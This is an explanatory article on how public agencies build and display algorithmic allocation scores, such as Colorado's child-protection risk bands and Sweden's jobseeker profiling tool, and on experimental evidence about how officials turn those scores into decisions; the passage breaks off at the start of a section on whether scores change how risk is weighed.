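# How civil servants turn algorithmic scores into decisions

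## What an allocation score is and how it is made

Public agencies rarely have enough investigators, training places or housing for everyone who might need them. Many now use a statistical tool to help sort cases. An official usually looks at the tool's output and then decides.

A teacher phones Douglas County, a wealthy outer suburb of Denver, Colorado, about a seven-year-old. The next morning, a caseworker and a few colleagues must decide whether to send an investigator to the family ("screen in" the report) or close the report without one ("screen out"). Their computer shows a score of 20 for the child, on a scale from 1 to 20. The child is invented, but the meeting and the scale are real. In *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) describe how they built the scoring tool and fitted it into the county's routine.

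The tool is an *allocation algorithm*, a rule or statistical model that ranks or sorts people so that an agency can share out something scarce, in this case investigators' time. The number it gives a case is the *score*. Most scores represent the predicted chance of a recorded event, called the *target outcome*. For the Douglas tool, the target outcome is the child's placement in foster care within two years of the report. The 20 is a *band*, a range of predicted chances that the tool shows as a single value. Some tools also propose an action, the *recommendation*, and these need a *cutoff*, the score at which the proposed action changes. The Douglas tool shows a band but makes no recommendation.

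A score has good *calibration* when predicted and actual frequencies agree. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if an algorithm gives a set of people a probability z of having an outcome, about a fraction z of them should turn out to have it. For example, about one in ten of the people scored at 10% should have the outcome. Calibration is a property of groups, so no single case can confirm or refute a score of 10%.

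The caseworkers decide, within limits, what to do with the 20. *Discretion* is an official's freedom to choose between the decisions that the rules permit. The county's trainers told staff that they could still screen out a case with a high score or screen in one with a low score.

Computer scientists often speak of a "human in the loop". Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, reserve that phrase for systems in which people do small tasks to help a machine perform better, such as labelling photographs or correcting errors. In a screening meeting, the computation helps a person make a decision by finding patterns in more data than anyone could read. Green and Chen call this an "algorithm in the loop". A photo-labelling system can be judged by the machine's output, but a screening tool has to be judged by the decisions people make with it, because a good score does not guarantee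 a good decision. In Green and Chen's experiment, 554 members of the public predicted whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. Those who saw a model's predictions did better than those who did not, but worse than the model alone. The participants were paid online workers, so the size of the gap may not carry over to judges or caseworkers.

### Checklists, formulas and experts

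A slide in APHSA's *Prediction Learning Prevention in Child Welfare Part 2* (2020), a webinar on predictive tools in child protection, lists four steps in the typical progression of decision-making: gut, rules, actuarial tools and predictive risk modelling. An actuarial tool, as in insurance, estimates a risk from how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases.

American child protection has followed roughly that path. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, describe how agencies began with unaided clinical judgement, gradually turned it into team procedures, and then shifted towards actuarial instruments. The most common system now is Structured Decision Making, a set of standard forms for decisions from the first report to the closing of the case. A worker fills in fixed items about the family. Some answers add points,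 others deduct them, and the total is the risk score. For example, an earlier investigation might add two points and an infant in the home might add one.

Anyone can check a sum like that by hand, which is an advantage. But the total depends on how the worker filled in the items, and Haim and Vaithianathan add that the points are typically the same across many states and counties, with no check that they suit the place. A predictive risk model instead uses records that the agency already holds and bases its weights on what happened in past cases. Their comparison favours predictive models, which may reflect the fact that Vaithianathan has led the building of several. Such a model can use only what has been recorded about a family.

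The argument for using formulas goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas and found that the formulas often did as well or better. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a 1996 review by Grove and Meehl for the same point, and work by Baird and Wagner from 2000 for the claim that actuarial instruments outperform clinical methods in child protection. Formulas do well partly because they give the same fact the same weight every time, while officials weigh it differently from one another and from one day to the next.

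Douglas County's past screening decisions show what the developers hoped to improve. Vaithianathan and colleagues went back to reports from January 2016 to April 2017 and calculated the scores the children would have had. The county had screened in 46% of the children with a score of 1, and only 0.3% of those went into care within two years. It had screened out over 40% of the children with a score of 20, and 27% of those were reported again and went into care. The teams and the model often disagreed, and some of the county's effort was surely misdirected. But the figures don't establish how often the teams were wrong. Staff knew the allegation in each case, which the model didn't use, and an investigation can be right even when it ends with the child safely at home.

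Haim and Vaithianathan point to legal, reputational and political reasons why agencies do not let formulas decide, even if formulas predict well. There is also a reason of principle, since Meehl's comparison was about forecasts and a forecast is only one part of a decision. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, observe that many policy decisions balance reducing risk against competing goals, so a more accurate prediction need not produce a better decision. A bail judge, for instance, has to guard against a missed trial and also protect the liberty of someone no court has convicted. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen add that people also expect official decisions to be consistent, correctable and ethical, and that algorithms adapt poorly to new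 or marginal circumstances.

Unaided judgement has weaknesses too. Before Colorado, Allegheny County (2020), in Pennsylvania, planned a similar risk score, and one contributor to its ethical review warned against romanticising either clinical or actuarial systems. He wanted each to make up for the other's weaknesses. Most of the tools that agencies now use are meant to do this, and whether they succeed depends a good deal on what goes into the score.

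### The Swedish employment service's tool

In March 2020 the Swedish Public Employment Service began using a profiling tool to direct help to jobseekers likely to stay out of work for a long time. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) uses internal documents and staff interviews to describe the version in use in 2022.

The score is based on 26 inputs. When jobseekers register online, they enter their age, gender, education, country of birth and any disability, as well as the occupation they want, their experience in it and the hours they are looking for. The service adds its own records of their earlier spells of unemployment and earlier programmes, and data on their postcode area: unemployment, median income, schooling, the mix of households and the share of residents with non-European citizenship.

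The model relies on postcode data more heavily than its designers would have liked. They could use only data from a single database, could not verify what jobseekers reported about themselves, and had little other information about individuals. As a result, the model does not distinguish well between jobseekers from the same area.

The model uses these inputs to predict a jobseeker's chance of getting a full-time job within six months and their chance of getting a part-time job in the same period. The score is the sum of the two. In an invented example, a jobseeker with a 25% chance of full-time work and a 10% chance of part-time work gets 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. A higher score means better prospects, the reverse of the Colorado scale. Rambjer warns against reading the score as a probability. Adding two probabilities gives the chance of one event or the other only when both cannot happen to the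 same person, and somebody can take a part-time job in March and a full-time one in May. A score of 0.35 therefore does not mean that 35 in 100 such people will find work, and the simple test of calibration does not apply.

Next the tool turns the score into one of three recommendations:

- *Independent search*: the jobseeker looks for work mostly alone, with digital self-service tools.
- *Job search assistance*: a private company provides coaching, help with applications and job referrals.
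- *Intensive support*: labour market training, language courses or a closer assessment at a local office.

The cutoffs between these depend on how long a person has been out of work. Until 7 September 2022, the tool recommended independent search to everyone with a score above 0.2 who had been unemployed for no more than 250 days. Those below 0.2 got intensive support, and job search assistance became possible only after 250 days. From 8 September, the cutoff for independent search stayed at 0.2 only for the first 180 days, then rose with the length of unemployment. Someone on day 240 with a score just over 0.2 would have been recommended independent search on 7 September, but a day later the same person, with the same prospects, could qualify for job search assistance. The model was the same, but the agency had moved the cutoff, which is a choice about how much help to give and when.

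The agency also used the score to set prices. It split job search assistance into three tracks that in principle offered the same services, and paid the private companies more for jobseekers with poorer prospects so that the companies would not pick only the easy cases.

The recommendation was independent search rather than a programme in about nine of every ten decisions in Rambjer's data, which cover central offices and exclude some groups, including jobseekers under 25. At the first meeting, a caseworker could correct the inputs and run the model again. When caseworkers ran it for the first time after a jobseeker registered, the recommendation changed in 5% of cases.

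By the agency's own count, the tool classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. When the agency checked case files by hand, it found that 20 to 25% of them mentioned a job or course of study that was missing from the register. The model was trained on that register, so its training data showed some people as not having found work when they had. Some of the tool's apparent mistakes may also be errors in the register.

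The agency argues that 68% is a conservative figure because its help changes the outcomes. If the model predicts that a woman will stay unemployed, but the service trains her and she finds a job, the prediction is counted as an error, even though it may have been right about her chances without training. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the programmes work.

A single accuracy figure does not show whether errors differ between groups. The tool recommended a programme for about 16% of immigrants and about 7% of natives. Some of that gap reflects real differences in job prospects, but about 7 percentage points remained after Rambjer adjusted for them, which suggests that the model overestimated the difference between the two groups. Country of birth was one of the inputs, but that alone does not prove that it caused the gap.

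In April 2023 the service replaced the model. The new model is trained on everyone on the register, rather than only new registrants as before, and uses how long a person has been out of work as an input. The agency puts the new model's accuracy at 74.9%. Rambjer found that caseworkers on average did not improve on the tool by overriding it, but that finding concerns the older, weaker model.

### The Colorado child-protection model

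Two Colorado counties appear often in research on child-protection scores, and their numbers are easy to mix up. One is Douglas, and the other is a larger county that Grimon and Mills (2025) do not name in *Better Together?*, which reports the randomised trial they ran there. The Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology developed both counties' tools, which use the same kind of formula, the same target and the same 20 bands. The tools were trained on different data, and a given band means different things in the two counties.

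Nobody keeps a complete record of harm to children, so the developers had to predict an event that the state does record. For Douglas they tried four: placement in foster care within 12 or 24 months for children whose reports the county screens in, and a new report within 12 or 24 months for children whose reports it screens out. They chose placement within 24 months, a serious event that usually means someone found serious danger. Placement is also an act of the agency itself, so a child in danger whom no investigator visits will not be recorded as a placement, and a county that removes children more readily will record more placements from the same families.

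To build the Douglas model, Vaithianathan and colleagues assembled 221,519 records from the Denver area and neighbouring Larimer County, dating from January 2015 to September 2016. Each record covers one child on one report, so a call about a boy that also names his two sisters produces three records. The developers fitted the model to about 70% of the records and tested it on the other 30%. The larger county's model used about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014.

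Every record in the Douglas data carries 460 predictors. (There were 501 until the developers dropped the 41 that related to race.) They fall into five groups:

| What the predictors cover | Number |
|---|---|
| Benefits and other public programmes | 218 |
| Past reports, allegations, placements and juvenile justice cases | 155 |
| Age and gender of the people on the report | 51 |
| Who appears on the current report, and in what role | 26 |
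| Court and welfare cases now open | 10 |

Nearly half the predictors concern public benefits, which poorer families use more, but the number of predictors of one kind doesn't show how much they influence the score. Grimon and Mills report that in the larger county, most of the predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection.

The formula that joins the predictors is a logistic regression. It multiplies each predictor x by a weight b, adds everything up, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

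p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ))

In an invented example, a total of −3 gives a probability of about 5%, and a total of −2 gives about 12%. Until the total is squeezed into a probability, the method adds up points, as the old checklist did. But a computer now sets the points by picking the weights that best fit the past cases.

With hundreds of predictors, weights chosen without any constraint would fit chance patterns in the old data and then predict poorly for new families. The developers therefore used a penalised version called LASSO, which finds the best fit while keeping the sum of the absolute weights, |b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|, within a fixed limit. Because every weight counts towards the limit, a predictor that adds little gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out, which leaves a shorter formula that is easier to inspect. On the Douglas test data, a more complex method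 called XGBoost, which combines hundreds of small decision trees, predicted somewhat better, but the developers kept LASSO because it was easier to run and interpret.

In the last step, the developers rank the predicted probabilities from the whole Denver region and divide them into 20 equal groups, or bands. The lowest 5% get a 1 and the highest 5% get a 20, so a band is a rank within the region. Douglas families are on average at lower risk than families elsewhere in the region, so the county has more low scores than high ones. When a report names several children, it gets the highest score among them.

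The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the model gave a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen child who went into foster care within two years than to a randomly chosen child who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The larger county's model has an AUC of 0.76, so it ranks such a pair correctly about three times in four. Grimon and Mills give 0.72 for Allegheny County's tool.

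The 0.76 and Sweden's 68% measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the two tools. Accuracy depends on the cutoff and on how common the outcome is. If 5 children in 100 go into care, a tool that predicts "no" for every child is 95% accurate but useless, and its AUC is 0.5. The AUC, however, depends only on the order of the children. Halving every predicted probability would make the predictions far too low but leave the AUC unchanged, so calibration has to be checked separately. Vaithianathan and colleagues checked it for Douglas with the regional test data and found that Black and non-Black children with the same score went into care at about the same rate, as did Hispanic and non-Hispanic children.

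They also asked whether the score tracks harm as well as placement. Among children in the region who later suffered a severe, near-fatal or fatal incident, about 27% had scored 19 or 20 on a report more than 60 days earlier. If the score were unrelated to harm, we would expect about 10%, or slightly more because the developers counted each child's highest score and some children had several. The score is therefore related to harm, but most of these children had no earlier score of 19 or 20. The relationship may also be weaker for some groups. Children who scored 17 or above were 3.9 times as likely as the rest to have a later fatal or near-fatal case, but the ratio was 5.6 for Hispanic children and 1.4 for Black children. The numbers are too small to show whether this difference is real. In the larger county, Grimon and Mills found that hospital records, which the developers had never seen,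 also showed more harm among children with higher scores.

### What the scores leave out

The teacher's phone call plays almost no part in the child's score of 20. Neither Colorado model uses the allegation in the current report as an input. The 26 Douglas predictors from the current report record who is on it: how many alleged victims there are, how many other children, and whether this child is an alleged victim or a sibling. With the same people on the form, the child's score would have been the same whether the teacher had reported a burn or a missing lunch.

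This was deliberate, and the trainers in both counties stressed it. The score summarises the past, but the legal question is about the new report. Grimon and Mills give two examples from the training. State law requires an investigation when a child has no history but there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whatever the score. A child with a long history will probably score high, but the county should not investigate if the new allegation does not legally amount to abuse or neglect.

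The databases leave other gaps. Unlike Allegheny's tool, the Douglas tool has no health records. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, note that it also leaves out parents' criminal records, which some other counties' tools include. A grandmother who has moved in to help will not appear unless someone has recorded her. The state system matches new reports to old files overnight, so the Douglas score arrives a day late, too late to help in an emergency.

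The Swedish score leaves out different information. At registration or at the first meeting, jobseekers answer eleven standard questions, including how well they speak Swedish, whether they have health problems, what they earned over the past year and whether they expect to find work within three months. None of those answers is among the score's 26 inputs. Motivation is also missing. A caseworker may notice it in conversation, but it cannot be read from a register. The score also estimates only a person's prospects, not how much a course or a coach would improve them.

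Even where the records are complete, a high score does not mean that a child will probably be placed in foster care. Eiermann and colleagues report that children with a score of 20 in Douglas County had a 35% chance of placement within two years. Children with scores below 9 had a chance of less than 5%, so a child with a score of 20 is at least seven times as likely to be placed. A score of 20 marks the riskiest twentieth of the region's reports, but placement is rare enough that most children in this group stay out of care. The score ranks children by risk, and a child's rank alone gives little indication of the odds of placement.

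The steps between bands are uneven too. In the larger county, a score of 1 means a chance of placement under 0.5%, a 15 means 14% and a 20 means 48%, so the last five steps add more than twice as much risk as the fourteen before them. In Douglas, a 20 means 35%, because each county's model was trained on data from different families and years. In both counties, even a child with the highest score is more likely not to be placed than to be placed.

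## How the score is shown

The model for Douglas County calculates each child's chance of entering foster care, and the screening team sees it as a dial. The designers could have shown the same result as a percentage, a colour, a word or a proposed action. Each of these leaves something out, and agencies with similar models have made different choices. The table compares four screens, using descriptions from Rambjer; Eiermann and colleagues; Grimon and Mills; and Haim and Vaithianathan.

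| Agency | Main item | What staff see with it |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish Public Employment Service | The recommended category | No score |
| Douglas County | The child's score on a dial from 1 to 20 | A chart of the placement rate at every score |
| The larger Colorado county | The highest score in the household | Each child's score, and the chance of placement in the bottom-left corner |
| A third county, in the western United States | A score from 1 to 20 | A colour from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high" |

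### Percentages and bands

A percentage keeps the most information, but only if the reader knows what it is a percentage of. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, advises against telling someone that the chance of developing diabetes is 10%, because it's unclear which people the figure describes. It recommends saying instead that each year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes. An equivalent statement for the highest band in Douglas County would be that about 35 of every 100 children reported with a score of 20 enter foster care within two years.

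Even when a score is given in a complete sentence, the wording can influence the reader. Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, review earlier experiments on this. People saw more danger in a risk of "1 in 10" than in one of "10 percent", probably because they could picture the one person. They were also more willing to confine someone described as 26% likely to be violent than someone described as 74% likely to be nonviolent, though both figures describe the same risk.

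In both Colorado counties, the screen showed the chance of placement along with a score from 1 to 20, but teams discussed only the score. Grimon and Mills report that workers in the larger county left out the percentage even though they knew that the chance of placement does not rise evenly with the score. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that teams in Douglas did the same because the dial was more prominent, and because placement rates differ only moderately across the middle of the scale, so staff may not have found them worth discussing.

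A band is a rank, but it is easy to read as an amount. In the larger county, on average, each step up to 15 adds about one percentage point to the chance of placement, and each step above 15 adds nearly seven. A 20 looks one-third higher than a 15, but the chance of placement is more than three times as high, at 48% compared with 14%.

Caseworkers can also misread scores near the middle of the scale. One Douglas team could not decide whether a report justified an investigation, so they looked up the score, which was 8, and thought it didn't help. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". But the chart next to the dial showed that every score below 9 meant a chance of placement under 5%, so an 8 indicated a low risk even though it was near the middle of the dial. The team might still have been right to investigate, because the model did not take the new allegation into account.

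Ranks are useful to a manager who wants to know whether investigators are visiting the riskiest families. The larger county investigates about 30% of its reports, and bands 15 to 20 hold the riskiest 30% of the children used for the ranking, so the manager needs to know who is in those bands. A team considering one family probably learns more from "14%" than from the band number "15". Neither county tried a screen with the percentage in large type and the band in the corner, so it is a guess that teams would have used it.

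### Colours and labels

The third county never told its staff what to do at each colour. Haim and Vaithianathan suspected that a team might still take "very high" as advice to investigate. To test this, they used regression discontinuity, comparing reports just below and just above the points where the colour and label change. Two such reports have almost the same predicted risk, but one appears in orange and the other in red. If the county investigates more of the red ones, the display is the likely cause.

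They found no effect at most of the cutoffs. The exception they emphasise is the step from orange ("high") to red ("very high"), where teams screened in more reports and sent more of them to a formal investigation. At the step from "very low" to "low", teams screened in fewer reports, the opposite of what a warning colour should do.

The result for red is therefore only suggestive. If chance, or some unmeasured difference between the cases, produced the odd result at the lowest cutoff, it could also have produced the result for red. The comparisons also included reports up to 0.10 away from each cutoff on the model's scale, so some reports counted in the comparisons at both 0.25 and 0.40. Much narrower ranges contained too few cases. Because the colour and the label change together, the method cannot separate the effect of red from the effect of the words "very high".

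The same data show the risk of displaying raw probabilities. The tool labelled about 17% of the reports that teams screened after its introduction "very high", which means a score of at least 0.73 on the model's scale. If those scores were true chances of placement, at least 12% of all the children would have gone into care, but about 2% did within two years. A screen that showed "73%" would have frightened people needlessly. An agency needs to check the model's calibration on local cases before it shows percentages.

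A label avoids false precision, but it leaves each reader to guess the number behind it. In the third county, "high" begins at a score of about 15. In the larger Colorado county, which has a similar tool, a 15 means about one chance in seven, which some caseworkers would call high and others would not. Health researchers have found the same problem with the public. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, draws on experiments that compared words, numbers and graphs among lay people reading about health, and it identifies imprecision as the difficulty with words. Caseworkers who see the same five labels every week may come to agree on what they mean, but only if they learn how the cases turned out.

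### A recommendation without a score

Swedish caseworkers see a category but never the score behind it, according to Rambjer. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the service, describes an automated recommendation that appears in the case management system.

Showing only the category hides how close a case was to the cutoff. In early 2022 the cutoff for most new jobseekers was 0.2, so people with scores of 0.21 and 0.80 both appeared as "independent search". A slightly different postcode could have changed the first person's recommendation. A caseworker with limited time would do well to examine that case more closely, but can't tell the two apart on the screen. It also hides the effect of corrections. When a caseworker fixes a wrong entry and reruns the model, the score may change a lot without crossing the cutoff, and the caseworker sees the same category as before.

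With a category, however, staff don't have to decide whether a score such as 12 means yes or no, a decision that troubled the Douglas teams. Rambjer's study does not compare caseworkers who saw the score with those who didn't, so it can't show whether hiding the score helps or harms.

A recommended action can protect the official who follows it from blame. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) cites research by Albright on American bail decisions, in which judges followed recommendations because doing so protected them if a defendant reoffended. A forecast gives no such protection, since it does not tell the official what to do. It may even expose the official to blame, because a supervisor can compare the result with the forecast.

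The paper's own evidence comes from the employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. The tool predicted how many days a new jobseeker would stay unemployed and showed the prediction on a coloured "barometer", whose colour changed at 90 and 180 days. Caseworkers saw the barometer for a random half of their cases. The analysis covers 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014, and the trial is much older than the paper.

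The service wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment. Instead, caseworkers became more likely to hold a second meeting within a month with people predicted to find work quickly. Referrals to programmes, sanctions and the number of job applications they demanded hardly changed. Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were protecting themselves, since a jobseeker who stays unemployed after a favourable forecast makes the caseworker look bad. A simple preference for easy cases fits the results less well, because when no prediction was displayed, caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with people they themselves expected to find work soon.

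The explanation is plausible, but the trial did not vary whether supervisors could see the forecast, which would have tested it directly. The forecasts were also very poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own guesses. The colours were probably not responsible, because the effect faded gradually as the predicted duration grew and did not depend on the exact points where the colour changed.

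### The highest score in the household

A report in the larger Colorado county names 2.24 children on average, and the screen shows the highest of their scores most prominently. This makes sense because the county sends an investigator to a household, and the chance that at least one child there will enter foster care can't be lower than the chance for the child at greatest risk.

The maximum tends to rise with the number of children. Suppose that 5% of children score 20 and that siblings' scores are independent. A household with one child would show a 20 in 5% of cases, and a household with three children would show one in 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Siblings share most of their family history, and Grimon and Mills say that their scores are usually close together, so the real difference must be much smaller. Still, a family with one high score and two low ones looks the same at first glance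 as a family with three high scores.

The county also lists the individual scores, which seems to have been enough to keep teams from overlooking the other children. Grimon and Mills analysed notes from team meetings and found that teams with the tool paid more attention to all the children on a report than teams without it. They evaluated the tool as a whole and did not test showing the maximum score against alternatives such as an average or a plain list.

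### Judgement first or score first

In Douglas County, the agency told teams to discuss a report, reach an assessment and only then open the score. In the larger county, a team member read the allegation aloud, somebody looked up the score, and then the team discussed the case. The Douglas order is meant to stop the score from influencing the team's initial assessment. The concern is that people who have already made up their minds will explain the score away.

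Green and Chen tested the order and several other display choices in the experiment reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They recruited 1,156 online workers in the United States for a task about criminal defendants and 732 for a task about loans. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people and estimated, in steps of ten percentage points, the chance that the defendant would break the terms of release or that the borrower would default.

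One group saw only the profile. Another also saw the model's prediction. Four more groups saw the prediction with a change:

- *Default*: the answer form already contained the model's prediction, and participants could alter it.
- *Update*: participants made their own estimate first, then saw the prediction and estimated again.
- *Explanation*: the screen listed the facts that had pushed the prediction up or down.
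- *Feedback*: after each estimate, participants learned what the person had really done.

The experimenters scored each estimate, and paid for it, with the formula 1 − (p − y)². Here p is the estimate, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A person who gives a borrower a 30% chance of default gets 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the borrower repays and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if the borrower defaults. The formula rewards honest estimates, because over many cases nobody can do better by exaggerating. These were the average scores:

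| Condition | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Prediction shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first (Update) | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Prediction, then outcome (Feedback) | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Making an estimate first gave the best results in both tasks. In the task about defendants, people who only saw the prediction closed 46% of the gap between unaided people and the model, while people who estimated first closed 60%. The advantage is small in absolute terms, about the same as the gain from making the model 1% better. The pre-filled form and the explanation both gave better results than no prediction, but neither differed measurably from showing the prediction alone.

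The reason for the advantage is not entirely clear, because people in the Update group did better than unaided participants even on their first estimates, before they saw the prediction for that case. With defendants, they scored 0.772 on these estimates, against 0.750 for unaided participants. They had apparently learned from the model's predictions on earlier profiles. This early gain accounts for about two-thirds of their total improvement with defendants and three-quarters with loans. A caseworker who has used a tool for years may already have learned most of what they can from its predictions in this way.

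Feedback made participants' estimates worse. After the first case, many moved their estimates towards 0% and 100%, because they had seen that a person either defaults or doesn't and began to guess which. An estimate of 30% looks wrong after every single case, although it may be exactly right across a hundred of them. Agencies that want staff to learn from results should probably show them results for groups of cases.

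The order also affected how participants treated Black and white defendants. When the prediction was simply on the screen, participants' estimates relative to the model's were on average 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The difference was 0.6 points in the Update group and 4.1 in the Feedback group. Green and Chen also measured how much a prediction influenced participants when it was higher than people's unaided estimates. Participants who simply saw such a prediction gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38. The gap was 0.07 in the Update group. Both measures show a smaller racial difference in the Update group than among participants who simply saw the prediction. The second comparison is less secure, because the researchers measured influence from each person's own first estimate in the Update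 group and from the average unaided estimate in the other groups.

Green and Chen's participants knew little that the model did not, so they generally did better the more closely they followed it. But a screening team has read the allegation, which the Colorado models never use, so it should sometimes depart from the score. In the experiment, the Douglas order made people's estimates a little more accurate and less biased, which supports using it. The better reason to use it in child protection would be that it protects a team's own knowledge, but the experiment does not show this.

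Field evidence does not settle the matter. In the Douglas transcripts, Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed after a high score. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved the choice of families to investigate in the larger county, where teams saw the score before deliberating. But the counties differ in their families, staff and training as well as in when teams saw the score. In Fribourg, caseworkers recorded their own forecast before any prediction appeared. About three months later, those who had seen the tool's prediction had revised their forecasts only slightly more than those who had not. By then both groups had learned much from the jobseekers, and only 37% of the cases had both forecasts on record.

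Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, question whether a tool should always give advice. Their system offers advice only when it is likely to improve the particular user's decision. In a large experiment, this worked better than always showing the advice. A public agency that copied it would need some record of what the official thought first, and would have to explain to families or jobseekers why the official saw a prediction in some cases and not in others.

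### More detail, graphs and warnings

Only one of these studies randomly varied the format of a score among people who work with such cases. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing was planning a risk scale for judges and wanted to know how to present it. In 2013 its researchers emailed a survey to staff in four counties, and Ruback and colleagues analysed replies from 200 people: 24 judges, 57 prosecutors, 30 public defenders, 73 probation officers and 16 others. About one in five recipients completed the survey, so the sample may lean towards people interested in the subject.

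Each participant read one-page summaries of six real cases, two each of burglary, theft and drug dealing, and estimated the chance that the offender would be arrested again within three years. The participant then saw the offender's score on a scale from 0 to 14 and made a second estimate. One group saw only the total, a second saw the points for the factors that had raised it, and a third saw the possible and actual points for all eight factors. Half of each group saw the rearrest rate for every score in a table and half saw it in a bar graph, with the offender's own score highlighted.

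The score itself affected people's estimates, 45% of which changed after they saw it. The largest shift was in a drug case, where participants first put the chance of rearrest at 64% on average. The rearrest rate for offenders with that score was 26%. After participants saw the score, their average estimate fell to 50%, a little over a third of the way to that rate. Everyone saw a score, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would have changed their estimates just because they were asked twice. But in all four cases where the average estimate shifted significantly, it moved towards the actuarial rate.

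The format hardly affected the estimates. The amount of detail made no measurable difference. The choice between table and graph mattered only for the two burglaries, where the graph went with higher estimates in one case and lower estimates in the other. That looks more like chance than an effect of graphs. Ruback and colleagues admit that with 200 people spread over six formats, they could have missed a modest effect.

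Participants liked full detail best, then partial detail, then the bare total, and at each level they preferred the graph to the table. An agency could reasonably give officials the detail they want, since there was no sign that it confused them, but it shouldn't expect better judgements as a result. Explanations also failed to make estimates more accurate in Green and Chen's experiment.

Some courts and agencies add a written warning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may use an algorithmic risk assessment at sentencing only if it comes with a warning about its limits. The warning is meant to help judges give the score the right weight by telling them its weaknesses.

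Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's idea. They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to consider fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence in them, but not their decisions about bail. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Engel and Grgić-Hlača then rewrote the warnings in plain language and added that machine predictions are not very accurate. The results were essentially the same.

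The participants were lay people, and a judge may read a warning differently. Still, a warning that is the same for every case will probably help little, because it can make readers trust all scores less but can't help them identify which score is wrong. A team could act on a more specific note, such as one explaining that this child's family moved to the state last month and that the model has almost no data on its history. None of these experiments tested that kind of warning.

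### Tested and untested choices

Asking staff for a judgement before showing them the score has the best experimental support, though the evidence comes from online workers and the gain in accuracy was small. It adds little work in a meeting where staff discuss the case anyway. The evidence mostly indicates that extra detail, graphs and standard warnings have no effect, so an agency can include them for other reasons, such as openness, but should not rely on them to prevent bad decisions. The evidence on colours is one field study with an uncertain result.

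The case for a more prominent percentage is strong, but it rests on arithmetic and on what observers heard teams say. None of these studies changed the screen to test the effect of making the percentage more prominent, showing the household's highest score, or hiding the score behind a recommendation. Such trials would not be hard to run, because the software in the larger Colorado county already showed or withheld the score at random for each household. It could as easily have shown half the teams "15" and the other half "14%".

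## From a predicted risk to a decision

A team that correctly reads a score of 15 as a 14% chance of foster care still has to decide whether 14% is enough to send an investigator. Green and Chen distinguish estimating a risk from then weighing it against other concerns, such as a family's liberty, the cost of acting and fairness between cases. An agency can check estimates against what happened later, but it can't check in the same way whether a team gave a family's privacy the right weight.

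*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for weighing false alarms against misses: act when the odds of the feared outcome are higher than the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. A team that regards a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless investigation should investigate when the odds exceed 1 to 9, a risk of 10%. A team that puts the ratio at four to one should investigate only above odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. If both teams put a child's risk at 14%, the first should investigate and the second should not. Sometimes the law determines the decision, as with a clear allegation of sexual abuse in Colorado.

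Some American bail courts separate predicting risk from deciding what to do about it. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool used in dozens of jurisdictions, calculates its scores the same way everywhere, from a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. Each jurisdiction then applies its own framework, based on local circumstances and values, to turn the scores into a recommendation about release, bail and monitoring (Imai, Shin and colleagues, *Triage Score*, 2026). Two defendants with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in different places. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an evaluation of the same tool, found that whether the judge's decisions were better than the recommendations depended on how bad outcomes, such as missed hearings, were weighed against unnecessarily harsh decisions. The judge's decisions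 were better unless a bad outcome was considered much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision.

### Does a score change the weighing?

Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves the estimate of risk without changing how people weigh that risk against other concerns. Green and Chen tested this in May 2020 with 2,140 online workers in the United States. About half considered criminal defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. Both tasks involve more than risk. A bail decision also affects the defendant's liberty, and a government that lends to people whom banks turn down has to accept some defaults.

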